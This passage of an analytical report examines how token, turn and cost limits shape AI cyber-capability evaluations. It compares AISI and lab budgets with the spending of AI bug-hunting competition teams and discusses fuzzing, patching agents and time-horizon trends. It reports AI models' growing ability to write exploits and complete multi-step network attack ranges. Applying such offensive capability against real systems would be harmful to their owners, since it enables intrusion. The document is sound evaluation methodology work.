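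Models sometimes stop before they reach the limit, so evaluators who report only the limit leave out part of the stopping rule. In the second of Anthropic's two ExploitBench modes, the scaffold prompted the model to keep trying whenever it gave up early without a full exploit. The average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16, with the limit still at 300 turns.

Anthropic is more precise about its tests of safeguards, in which an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the protected model, with eight runs for each model. Nothing about cyber testing seems to prevent the same precision for OSS-Fuzz.

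OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound and says that longer runs could reveal behaviour it did not see. This warning is fair, but readers cannot judge how much it matters without knowing how long the runs were. The same card reports Irregular's results on CyScenarioBench, a private set of multi-stage attack scenarios, but does not give the limit on turns or tokens. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the public description of that test, does not give one either.

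AISI has asked evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a tight budget. It notes that some organisations already do this, but not consistently.

### Why evaluators set limits

Cost is the obvious reason for these limits, although a single run is fairly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. The total is higher because evaluators need many tasks and several runs of each. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 narrow tasks with five runs per task. If the $10 average held across all 355 runs, testing one model would cost about $3,550, which is less than Team Atlanta spent on two competition challenges.

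That is affordable for a government institute, so comparability explains why AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit for tracking trends better than cost alone does. If AISI gave each new model a larger budget than the last, its trend line would reflect both better models and bigger budgets. It could rerun the old models at the new limit, but that costs money and is possible only if those models are still available.

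Budget limits also used to affect results less. AISI says that until recently many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. A low limit was then a sensible way to avoid paying for runs that were making no progress.

AISI's third reason is that its tasks have become too easy. Its longest narrow task takes a human expert 12 hours. The time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, so it can't be measured if the model succeeds at nearly every task up to 12 hours. AISI says this happens without the 2.5-million limit.

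Even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the method is close to failing. Six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the limit. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

The limit therefore partly serves to make old tasks harder. That is reasonable for measuring a trend, provided readers treat the result as the length of task a model can complete on 2.5 million tokens. Under such a limit, a model's time horizon can also grow because it uses fewer tokens for the same work, even if it can't solve anything new. Harder tasks would be better, but they take time to build, and results on them can't extend the old trend line. AISI is building harder ranges and plans to add active defences to them.

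### Tokens: the winner and the other finalists

Team Atlanta's system used 89 million tokens per competition challenge, about 36 times AISI's limit of 2.5 million. AISI's higher limits, 50 million and 100 million, are of the same order of magnitude as Team Atlanta's use.

The winner was not typical, however. This table divides each finalist's logged tokens per challenge by AISI's three limits.

| Team | Tokens per challenge | Compared with 2.5 million | Compared with 50 million | Compared with 100 million |
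|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 126 million | 50 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Team Atlanta | 89 million | 36 times | 1.8 times | 0.9 times |
| Shellphish | 46 million | 18 times | 0.9 times | 0.5 times |
| Theori | 17 million | 7 times | 0.3 times | 0.2 times |
| FuzzingBrain | 9.5 million | 4 times | 0.2 times | 0.1 times |
| Lacrosse | 2.9 million | 1.2 times | 0.06 times | 0.03 times |
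| 42-b3yond-6ug | 2.4 million | 1.0 times | 0.05 times | 0.02 times |

The middle team, Theori, used seven times the lowest limit and a third of the 50 million tokens that AISI allows on harder tasks. The figures for Theori and Trail of Bits are too low because both systems stopped partway through the round. If the seven batches were equal in size, Theori used about 30 million tokens per challenge it worked on, and Trail of Bits used about 290 million.

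These ratios also compare the teams' spending with AISI's limits. Each team's model credit came to about $940 per challenge, enough for roughly 150 million tokens at the average price Team Atlanta paid. That limit is about 60 times AISI's lowest, three times its middle one and 1.5 times its highest.

Actual token use is harder to compare, because AISI reports the cost of its average run in dollars rather than tokens. If cost is proportional to tokens and the most expensive run used its full 50 million tokens, the average run used about 8 million. Team Atlanta used 11 times that estimate per challenge.

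### Dollars: a wider gap

Team Atlanta spent about $555 per challenge on model calls. In the earlier worked example, a run that stops at 2.5 million tokens costs about $1.40, so Team Atlanta spent about 400 times as much, not 36 times. The gap is smaller with newer models only because they cost more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the same run would cost about $3.70, and Team Atlanta's spending would be 150 times that.

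The gap is wider in dollars because an evaluation agent mostly re-reads cheap cached text, while Team Atlanta's system wrote about 12.5 million tokens per challenge. The agent in the worked example has written only about 31,000 tokens when it reaches the 2.5-million-token limit, so the gap in tokens written is again about 400-fold.

The same difference affects the claim that AISI's highest limit, 100 million tokens, matches what the winner, Team Atlanta, used. Judging by what Heelan and Hacktron paid, a long agent run costs about $1 per million tokens, so a run that used the full limit would cost around $100. That is less than a fifth of what Team Atlanta spent on models per challenge, and about a twentieth of its total spending per challenge, including cloud computers.

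### Hours and parallel agents

The next table compares some of the engineered systems and bug hunts with the evaluations. AISI's cost figures for 2.5 million and 100 million tokens are the estimates above, and a dash means that no figure is available.

| Target | Tokens per target or attempt | Model cost | Time | Agents or runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, one challenge | 89 million | $555 | Up to 6 or 12 hours | Many modules, including 8 patching agents |
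| Heelan, QuickJS exploit | 50 million for the first success | About $150 for all agents | Just over 3 hours | 4 agents |
| Hacktron, Chrome exploit | 2.33 billion | $2,283 | One week | 22 sessions, with human help |
| Anthropic, search of OpenBSD | — | Under $20,000 | — | 1,000 runs |
| OpenAI, browser exploit | — | — | 41 hours | Up to 64 subagents |
| AISI, easier narrow task | Up to 2.5 million | About $1.40 | — | 5 separate runs |
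| AISI, harder narrow task | Up to 50 million | About $10 on average | — | 5 separate runs |
| AISI, The Last Ones | Up to 100 million | Up to about $100 | — | 5 or 10 separate runs |
| Irregular, 1,000 turns | — | Under $1 to nearly $100 | — | — |
| Anthropic, ExploitGym | — | — | Up to 2 or 6 hours | — |

McFadyen and colleagues' measurements on Terminal-Bench suggest that an agent uses about 2.5 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 50 million tokens would last nearly a day, but Heelan's agent used that many in just over three hours. AISI's higher token limits can therefore allow runs as long as a competition challenge, but its lowest limit almost certainly can't.

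Evaluations differ from these systems more in how their agents work together than in how many tokens they use. AISI repeats a task to estimate how often a model succeeds, and each run starts from scratch. Five runs of 50 million tokens add up to 250 million, nearly three times Team Atlanta's use per challenge, and ten attempts at The Last Ones can add up to a billion. But each run can't use what earlier runs discovered, whereas Team Atlanta's agents and fuzzers passed promising inputs to one another. Irregular acknowledges that CyScenarioBench doesn't yet fully cover cooperation between agents either.

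Anthropic's OpenBSD search differs from an evaluation mainly in the number of runs. Each run cost under $20 on average, close to AISI's $10 average on its narrow tasks. Anthropic made 1,000 runs on one operating system, while AISI makes five per task. An evaluator that spent as much per run as Anthropic but made only five runs would spend about 200 times less on each target.

### Why the match is imperfect

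A competition challenge was a whole codebase with an unknown number of flaws, while a narrow task is usually one puzzle with one flag. Searching a large program should take more tokens than solving a puzzle, so a ratio of 36 doesn't mean AISI's agents have a thirty-sixth of the budget they need.

The competition systems also had to write patches. If Team Atlanta used a quarter of its tokens for patching, in line with its budget, it used about 67 million per challenge to find and prove flaws, 27 times AISI's lowest limit. It used some of those tokens to search challenges in which nobody had planted a flaw.

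Narrow tasks can still be large, and the 2.5-million-token limit AISI uses to track trends is tight relative to human effort, even by AISI's own standards. On The Last Ones, AISI allows 5 million tokens for each hour that an expert would need. On its longest narrow task, the 2.5-million limit allows about 200,000 tokens per hour, or 24 times less.

Raising an evaluation's token limit to 89 million would also not give its agent the 18,000 core-hours that Team Atlanta planned for each challenge.

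OpenAI's expert-supervised tests come closest to the conditions of a real bug hunt. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. Experts watched for safety but could not suggest ideas. The model had a working exploit after 29 hours, but experts found that the test version lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours. The 41-hour total is more than three times the longest window in the competition.

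## Do models solve more when an evaluation's budget is raised?

On hacking tasks, models generally solve more when evaluators raise the budget, and newer models gain more than older ones. The size of the gain depends on the tasks and on how tight the old limit was.

Evaluators can make one set of runs with a high limit and count each success only at budgets large enough to include it, instead of making separate runs for each budget. Kassianik and colleagues do this with their dollar caps, and McFadyen and colleagues build their capability curves this way. A curve built like this can't fall as the budget grows, so a rise is not evidence by itself. The steepness of the rise matters, as does whether it continues up to the limit. The method also assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under a smaller limit, which is more plausible if the agent isn't told its limit.

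### From 2 million to 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a joint study of larger budgets. Each tested models released in November 2025 and older models on a subset of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used context compaction. Success rates rose with budget for both groups, but at high budgets the newer models kept improving while the older ones gained little. AISI concludes that recent models can make use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allow.

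Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That would be about six tasks in a suite of 71, the size McFadyen and colleagues later used, so the true share for tasks of this kind could be between about 4% and 17%. AISI says its samples are large enough to show the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely. It also can't say how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. But the model must matter, because newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

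### The price of a constant gain

In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates the possible effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how quickly costs grow. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes log₂(25) = 4.64 doublings, so each doubling adds

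(30 − 5) / 4.64 = 5.4 percentage points.

Reaching 60% would take another 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens per run. The next table lists points on the line, with costs calculated at about $1 per million tokens, the price Heelan and Hacktron paid for long runs.

| Budget per run | Success rate on the line | Cost of using the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5% | $2 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $10 |
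| 50 million | 30% | $50 |
| 250 million | 42.5% | $250 |
| 1.25 billion | 55% | $1,250 |
| 2.4 billion | 60% | $2,400 |

The budget in the last row is plausible for a real attack, since Hacktron's researcher used 2.33 billion tokens on a single Chrome exploit. But it would be very expensive for an evaluator who runs dozens of tasks five times each.

The line may not hold that far. A constant gain per doubling means that as many runs first succeed between 2 million and 4 million tokens as between 20 million and 40 million. Whether this happens depends partly on which tasks the evaluators chose. The curve flattens if few tasks need hundreds of millions of tokens, or if the model can't solve the remaining tasks at any budget. It could steepen if many tasks need slightly more than the current limit. The line can't hold at every budget, because it falls below zero at about 1 million tokens and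 eventually passes 100%.

Agents may also use tokens inefficiently in very long runs. *When Agents Slow Down* tested coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on four open-ended benchmarks where solutions can keep improving. After the first few context compactions, the agents improved no faster than they would have by restarting repeatedly and keeping the best attempt. With repeated restarts, the study's rating rises by the same amount each time the number of tokens doubles. Expert human contestants in programming competitions improved faster than that, which suggests they learned from their earlier work in a way the agents did not. This result may not apply to hacking tasks, which usually have a definite goal instead of a solution to polish.

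### How much growth is left at the limit

McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a curve is still rising when the evaluation stops. If *y*(*B*) is the score at a budget of *B* tokens, then

growth at the cap = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2).

Dividing the gain from the last budget doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, converts it into the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. In AISI's illustration, 5.4 points per doubling becomes about 18 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if it is below 1 point per tenfold increase.

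They applied the measure to ten models on AISI's 71 narrow tasks, with five runs per task and a limit of 50 million tokens. The models ranged from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. All ten were still improving at the limit.

That finding shows that no model had stopped improving, but the threshold is too low to show that another doubling of the budget would add much to any model's score. Each model made 355 runs, so one success is worth 0.28 points. A single run that first succeeds between 25 million and 50 million tokens gives a growth of 0.94, just below the threshold. Two such runs give 1.9, which is enough to count as continued improvement.

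McFadyen and colleagues all work at AISI and reused cyber results that AISI had already collected, so their work is also not an independent confirmation of the March study.

Their comparison of older and newer models explains more. They separate progress into three parts: how many tasks a model can solve in at least two of five runs, how often it succeeds on those tasks, and how many output tokens each success takes. For a cyber task of average difficulty, their regressions estimate these changes between the oldest and newest models:

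| Measure | Change over the year |
|---|---|
| Chance that the model can solve the task in at least two of five runs | Up 49 percentage points |
| Success rate per run on tasks it can solve | Up 22 percentage points |
| Output tokens per success | Down about 75% |

Newer models need fewer tokens for the same task, so they are less likely to run out under a low limit. But they also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens. The second effect seems to be larger on the cyber tasks, because newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in budget. The rank correlation between this gain and release date was 0.94. A low limit therefore understates the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones.

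### Attacks on whole networks

AISI's cyber ranges show the effect of budget more sharply because an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. AISI reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones, its 32-step range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have scored zero completions, and the evaluation could not have shown which ones could finish with a larger budget.

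Progress looks more gradual when measured in steps completed. In April 2026, AISI found that models continued to complete more steps as their budgets rose to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, and in July it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table combines AISI's results with those CAISI (2026) published from the joint assessment, all at the 100-million-token limit. A dash means no figure is available.

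| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer version | — | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | — | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | — |

Ten runs are too few for a precise ranking. A difference as large as three completions versus six would be quite likely even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able. The gap between 11 steps and 22 is more informative and shows how much models can differ on the same budget.

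A full run of The Last Ones is inexpensive. McFadyen and colleagues list about $80 for it in a table of published evaluation limits. They list this as a cost cap, but it is more likely what a run actually cost, because the table also includes the $60 that AISI reported for its most expensive run on its narrow tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues find that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off. They suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. One extra step in one of the five 32-step runs would have put the growth measure at about 2, so levelling off here means that no run got any further between 50 million and 100 million tokens. AISI had reported in April that the first version of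 Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so two versions of one model can need different limits.

A better model can also make a large budget unnecessary. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, less than the listed cost of a run on The Last Ones, a much easier target. A set-up error gave the model a head start, so a run without the error may cost somewhat more.

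### Time horizons at different budgets

A time horizon also depends on how many tokens the evaluator allows. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. To estimate a horizon at another budget, AISI counts only successes within that budget, then fits a curve relating success to task length.

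The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar comparison by Lyptus Research, which used a 50% success rate instead of 80%. The next table compares Lyptus's result with two from AISI. The last column shows the average effect of doubling the budget.

| Model | Horizon at the smaller budget | Horizon at the larger budget | Increase per doubling of tokens |
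|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, AISI | About 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | About 14 hours at 50 million | 57% |
| One recent model, AISI | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million | About 4 hours at 50 million | 51% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Lyptus Research | 3.1 hours at 2 million | 10.5 hours at 10 million | 69% |

The horizons can't be compared across the two organisations because the tasks and success rates differ. But doubling the token budget had a similar effect in all three cases, lengthening the horizon by 50% to 70%.

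The 14-hour figure is the least certain. In May 2026, AISI had no narrow task longer than 12 hours and could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token limit. Its later estimate at 50 million tokens uses a penalised fit, which can give a finite answer even when a model almost never fails. If AISI had not added longer tasks by then, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the suite.

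A larger budget also makes progress look faster. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of frontier models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models from the past year, AISI finds that the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the slower trend is a doubling every 4.7 months, the steeper one is a doubling every 2.9 months, or about 17-fold growth in a year instead of sixfold. This conversion is rough because the 4.7-month and 60% figures cover different periods.

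Raising the budget changes the estimated pace of progress almost as much as three months of new models and analysis did. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI's estimate had already fallen from eight months to 4.7, which makes the trend 70% steeper.

Similar doubling times don't confirm either of AISI's trends. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months using software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests how long AI models can work unaided. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's own estimate was about 3.6 months by November. These estimates come from different tasks, models and evaluation rules, so they can't show which token budget gives the right rate for hacking.

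All of these trends are averages, and AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

The time horizon rises with budget because tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens. AISI compared human time with token use on 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, it used the fewest tokens that any tested agent had needed to succeed. This leaves out much of the waste in a typical run, so AISI believes the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens.

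The relationship is a power law. If *H* is the time a skilled human needs and *c* is a constant, then

tokens needed = *c* × *H*^*a*,

and AISI gives a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With *a* = 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With *a* = 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, while short tasks still get a full attempt.

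AISI's examples suggest a steeper rise than this formula gives. AISI says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, but a billion tokens is 1,000 times a million, which would need an exponent of about 1.9. The examples are round numbers, so they may be imprecise. Or the exponent may describe human time as a power of tokens, rather than tokens as a power of human time.

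With 20 times the tokens, models should complete tasks 20 to 70 times as long if the formula is right as written, or 8 to 20 times as long if the exponent applies the other way round. The frontier horizon rose about sevenfold, which is closer to the second range. The increase may fall short of both ranges because a horizon requires success 80% of the time, while the power law describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task.

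Individual results also vary widely around the trend:

| Task | Human time | Tokens | Tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's six longest narrow tasks, Mythos Preview | 8 to 12 hours | At most 2.5 million | At most about 310,000 |
| The Last Ones, smallest budget that allowed completion | About 20 hours | 30 million | 1.5 million |

Mythos Preview solved the six narrow tasks on every attempt, so its low token use was not due to luck. An evaluator following AISI's rule of millions of tokens per hour would have set a far higher limit than the model needed on those tasks, though the rule would have worked well on The Last Ones. AISI acknowledges this variation and expects the minimum budget to change as models improve.

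Evidence from much longer tasks is more limited. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not.

### Where a larger budget adds little

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with higher budget limits than evaluators typically use. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations). The table gives the average gain across models. Because the budget increases differ so much, the last column divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

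| Benchmark | Typical limit | Raised limit | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Per doubling of the budget, the gain on Terminal-Bench is close to the gain on FrontierMath. The total gain on Terminal-Bench is small only because the budget rose so little. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems.

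SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence against a general benefit from larger budgets, since nearly doubling an already large limit added almost nothing. Smaller limits do hold models back on such tasks. AISI says that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, although it doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or percentage points. Performance on SWE-Bench Pro evidently rises, then flattens before 30 million tokens.

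Scores may level off because models start repeating answers before they use up their tokens. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, when the agent was told whether each answer was right, 31% of all runs ended this way and only 0.3% used up their budget. A larger budget could not have helped the 31%, because the repetition rule had already stopped them. On Terminal-Bench, where the curve was still rising, 13% of runs used up their budget. A flat curve can therefore reflect the stopping rule and the scaffold as well as the model's ability.

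AISI notes that, judging by METR's results on software tasks, gains at high token budgets may not extend to all software engineering. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), citing work by Toby Ord, who studies inference scaling, describes sharply diminishing returns from extra inference on METR's time horizon. In AISI's cyber results, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same gain over the range tested, so returns per token diminish but do not plateau in that range.

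Raising the budget may help less on defensive security work than on hacking. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap on their log-analysis questions, its score rose by less than a point. Tool calls rose by only 11%, from 4,450 to 4,938, so most runs had probably finished before reaching the old cap. The strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls per question.

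A small budget increase can also raise the score by too little to detect. On the line in AISI's illustration, doubling the budget adds 5.4 points, or about two of Cybench's 40 tasks. Random variation between runs could easily hide a gain of that size, which may be why doubling the limit made little difference in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

### Telling the agent when it has succeeded

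In AISI's high-budget cyber runs, the agent received feedback on whether it had completed the task. This could inflate the benefit of a larger budget, because an agent told that its answer is wrong may keep working when it would otherwise stop. McFadyen and colleagues could not test this on the cyber tasks, since AISI had collected all of those results with feedback, but they did test it on the other five benchmarks. The agent was told whether each submission was correct in half of those runs, and only that its answer had been saved in the other half.

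Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing resubmission raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. The effect on the other three benchmarks was not statistically significant.

Those gains come from repeated submissions rather than a higher token limit. For the budget increases in the table above, feedback mattered only on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On Terminal-Bench the gains were 1.2 points with feedback and 1.3 without, and on SWE-Bench Pro the two gains were equal. Terminal-Bench is probably the closest of the five to hacking, because the agent works at a command line and can see what its commands do. That suggests feedback explains little of the gain on AISI's tasks, although the Terminal-Bench budget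 was less than doubled.

Feedback is more realistic for some targets than for others. An agent that steals a file or crashes a program can usually tell that it has succeeded, and many hacking competitions use flags in a recognisable format. An agent searching source code for a flaw in a program's logic often has no such signal, so a larger budget may produce more false reports instead of more real finds.

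## How much of the engineered systems' advantage comes from budget?

An engineered bug-finding system can differ from an evaluation agent in five ways that affect results. It may use more tokens, make more parallel attempts, have extra tools such as fuzzers, or run on a newer model. Its task may also be easier or come with better clues about where the flaw is. Only the first two are purely matters of budget, and most of the systems described so far differ in several of these ways.

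The best evidence suggests that budget is not the main cause of the engineered systems' advantage. In controlled tests, changing the method has improved results much more than adding compute. But no published comparison seems to vary all five factors on the same targets, so budget's share of the advantage is still unknown.

| Possible cause | Test that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| More tokens | Same agent, model and targets, with a higher limit per run |
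| More parallel attempts | Same total budget, spent on one long run or several short ones |
| Added tools | Same model and total cost, with and without the tools |
| Newer model | Same scaffold, budget and targets, with an old and a new model |
| Easier or better-signposted task | Same flaw, with and without the clue |

AISI's experiments with larger limits are tests of the first kind. They show that a plain agent solves more hacking tasks when it gets more tokens, but not whether it would match an engineered system that costs the same. The third test is hard to run fairly because a fuzzer uses processor time instead of tokens, and the evaluator has to count both against one budget.

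### What plain fuzzing finds

Zhang and colleagues measured how many of the competition's planted flaws a fuzzer could find without a language model. They ran it up to three times and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it. In 8,906 processor hours, it found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C, but only four of the 23 in Java).

The seven finalists together found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed. Since they found 54 planted flaws in all, they must also have missed two that fuzzing found. Individual teams missed others, mostly because of engineering problems. One flaw in systemd, a core component of Linux, caused a crash only the second time the program ran, so systems that tested each input once discarded inputs that could trigger it.

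The fuzzer had an advantage over the finalists because Zhang and colleagues ran it only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, while the teams had to work out which harnesses mattered. Running the fuzzer on every harness would remove that advantage and cost about $3,700, or about 4% of one team's cloud budget. This estimate assumes that each challenge included all of its project's harnesses, for a total of 780 across the 48 scored challenges. Running 16 cores on each harness for six hours would take about 75,000 processor hours, priced here at five cents an hour.

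Every finalist therefore had the budget for enough fuzzing to find about half of the planted flaws. The difficulty was keeping a system running for six days on unfamiliar software. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied simple techniques would have ranked in the top three.

Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* makes it unlikely, at least for Java, that the finalists could have found the other 22 flaws simply by fuzzing for longer on more machines. The team ran Jazzer, a widely used Java fuzzer, against 54 flaws it had collected from 22 Java projects. With three cores for 12 hours per target, Jazzer exploited eight flaws. With 50 cores for 24 hours, or 33 times the processor time, it again exploited eight.

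Half of the targets reached 95% of their final code coverage within 15 minutes. The remaining flaws needed inputs with a precise structure, such as a valid archive containing a malicious file path, and random changes almost never produce one. Of the 22 flaws that only the finalists found, 14 were in Java and eight were in C. Fuzzing works much better in C, so extra fuzzing probably explains few of the Java finds but could explain more of those in C.

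Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the improvement. Their clearest case is FuzzingBrain, which added only model-driven methods to ordinary parallel fuzzing and found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. For most flaws, though, they could not tell which part of a system had found them, because the teams' logs were incomplete and fuzzers and agents had worked on the same code at the same time.

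### What a clue is worth

Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in delta scans, although these scans contained only 30 of the 63 planted flaws. In delta scans, the code changes served as a strong clue. The changes in the delta scans with planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while the largest project had 4.9 million lines. An agent could read the whole change for a few cents and concentrate on the code it affected.

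This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the clue, because the organisers planted different flaws in the two kinds of scan. BountyBench, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, tests this more cleanly by varying how much agents know about a flaw, from nothing to a specific vulnerability to exploit. The agents did better the more they knew.

Engineered systems can look worse in a comparison with evaluations because they were given fewer clues. CyberGym's main test gives the agent a description of the flaw, which is more help than a finalist got even in a delta scan. A higher success rate on CyberGym would therefore not mean that the evaluation agent was better at finding flaws.

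### How far a simple patching agent gets

Zhang and colleagues also tested two simple patching agents on all 63 flaws. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Team Atlanta's system that searches the code, writes a patch, tests it and tries again. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than the Claude Sonnet 4 available to the finalists. Each agent ran three times per flaw and succeeded if at least one run produced a valid patch.

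| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed automatic checks | Flaws with a valid patch | Model cost | Cost per flaw validly patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | $119.53 | $3.62 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | $221.69 | $7.15 |

If a quarter of Team Atlanta's model spending went to patching, as planned, each of its 31 accepted patches cost about $240 in model calls, or 33 to 66 times the simple agents' cost.

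Most of this gap exists because the simple agents had an easier task. Zhang and colleagues gave both agents the crash report and an input that triggered the flaw, while the finalists had to find that input first. The finalists also had to handle duplicates and dozens of flaws at once, and nobody told them which patches were valid. Two reviewers checked the simple agents' patches by hand, which took two person-weeks. At $72 an hour, the rate Contrast Security assumed for an engineer, that review would cost about $5,800, or 17 times the model bill for both agents.

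Through their extra effort, the finalists together patched 16 flaws that neither simple agent could, including some where the crash report pointed to the wrong file. But the simple agents patched nine flaws that no finalist did. Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses to missing trigger inputs, too many flaws waiting at once and system failures. More credit would not have fixed these problems, since every team had money left.

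### Does model spending track results?

The table below shows the rank correlation between the seven teams' spending on models and each of three results. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The second column leaves out Lacrosse, which spent the least on models and came last on all three results.

| Result | All seven teams | Without Lacrosse |
|---|---|---|
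| Final score | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Points for proofs in Java challenges | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Accepted proofs | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Model spending correlates closely with the final score, but patching costs and crashes both inflate that correlation. Among the six teams whose systems worked reasonably well, spending has almost no relation to the number of accepted proofs, in large part because 42-b3yond-6ug had 41 proofs accepted after spending $1,100 on model calls.

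System crashes affected the Java results less, because the organisers released all but one of the planted Java flaws in the first two of the seven batches, when most systems were still running. Theori earned the most points for Java proofs, 31.6, and spent $11,500 on models over the whole competition. Team Atlanta earned 27.0 and spent $29,400. Trail of Bits and 42-b3yond-6ug earned almost the same, 21.3 and 21.1, although Trail of Bits spent about 19 times as much.

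Even this comparison is flawed. The spending totals cover both languages and the whole competition, and Team Atlanta missed the POI challenges, which contained seven of the 23 planted Java flaws. With six teams, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Measuring the effect of extra spending would require running the same system on the same targets with different budgets.

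### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared serial and parallel token use by dividing a fixed total among one, two, five or ten independent runs and calculating pass@k. The table shows the average success rates of six models at the highest total token budget. The last column gives the total token budget at which ten runs started to do better than one.

| Benchmark | Total limit | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs do better from |
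|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million tokens | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

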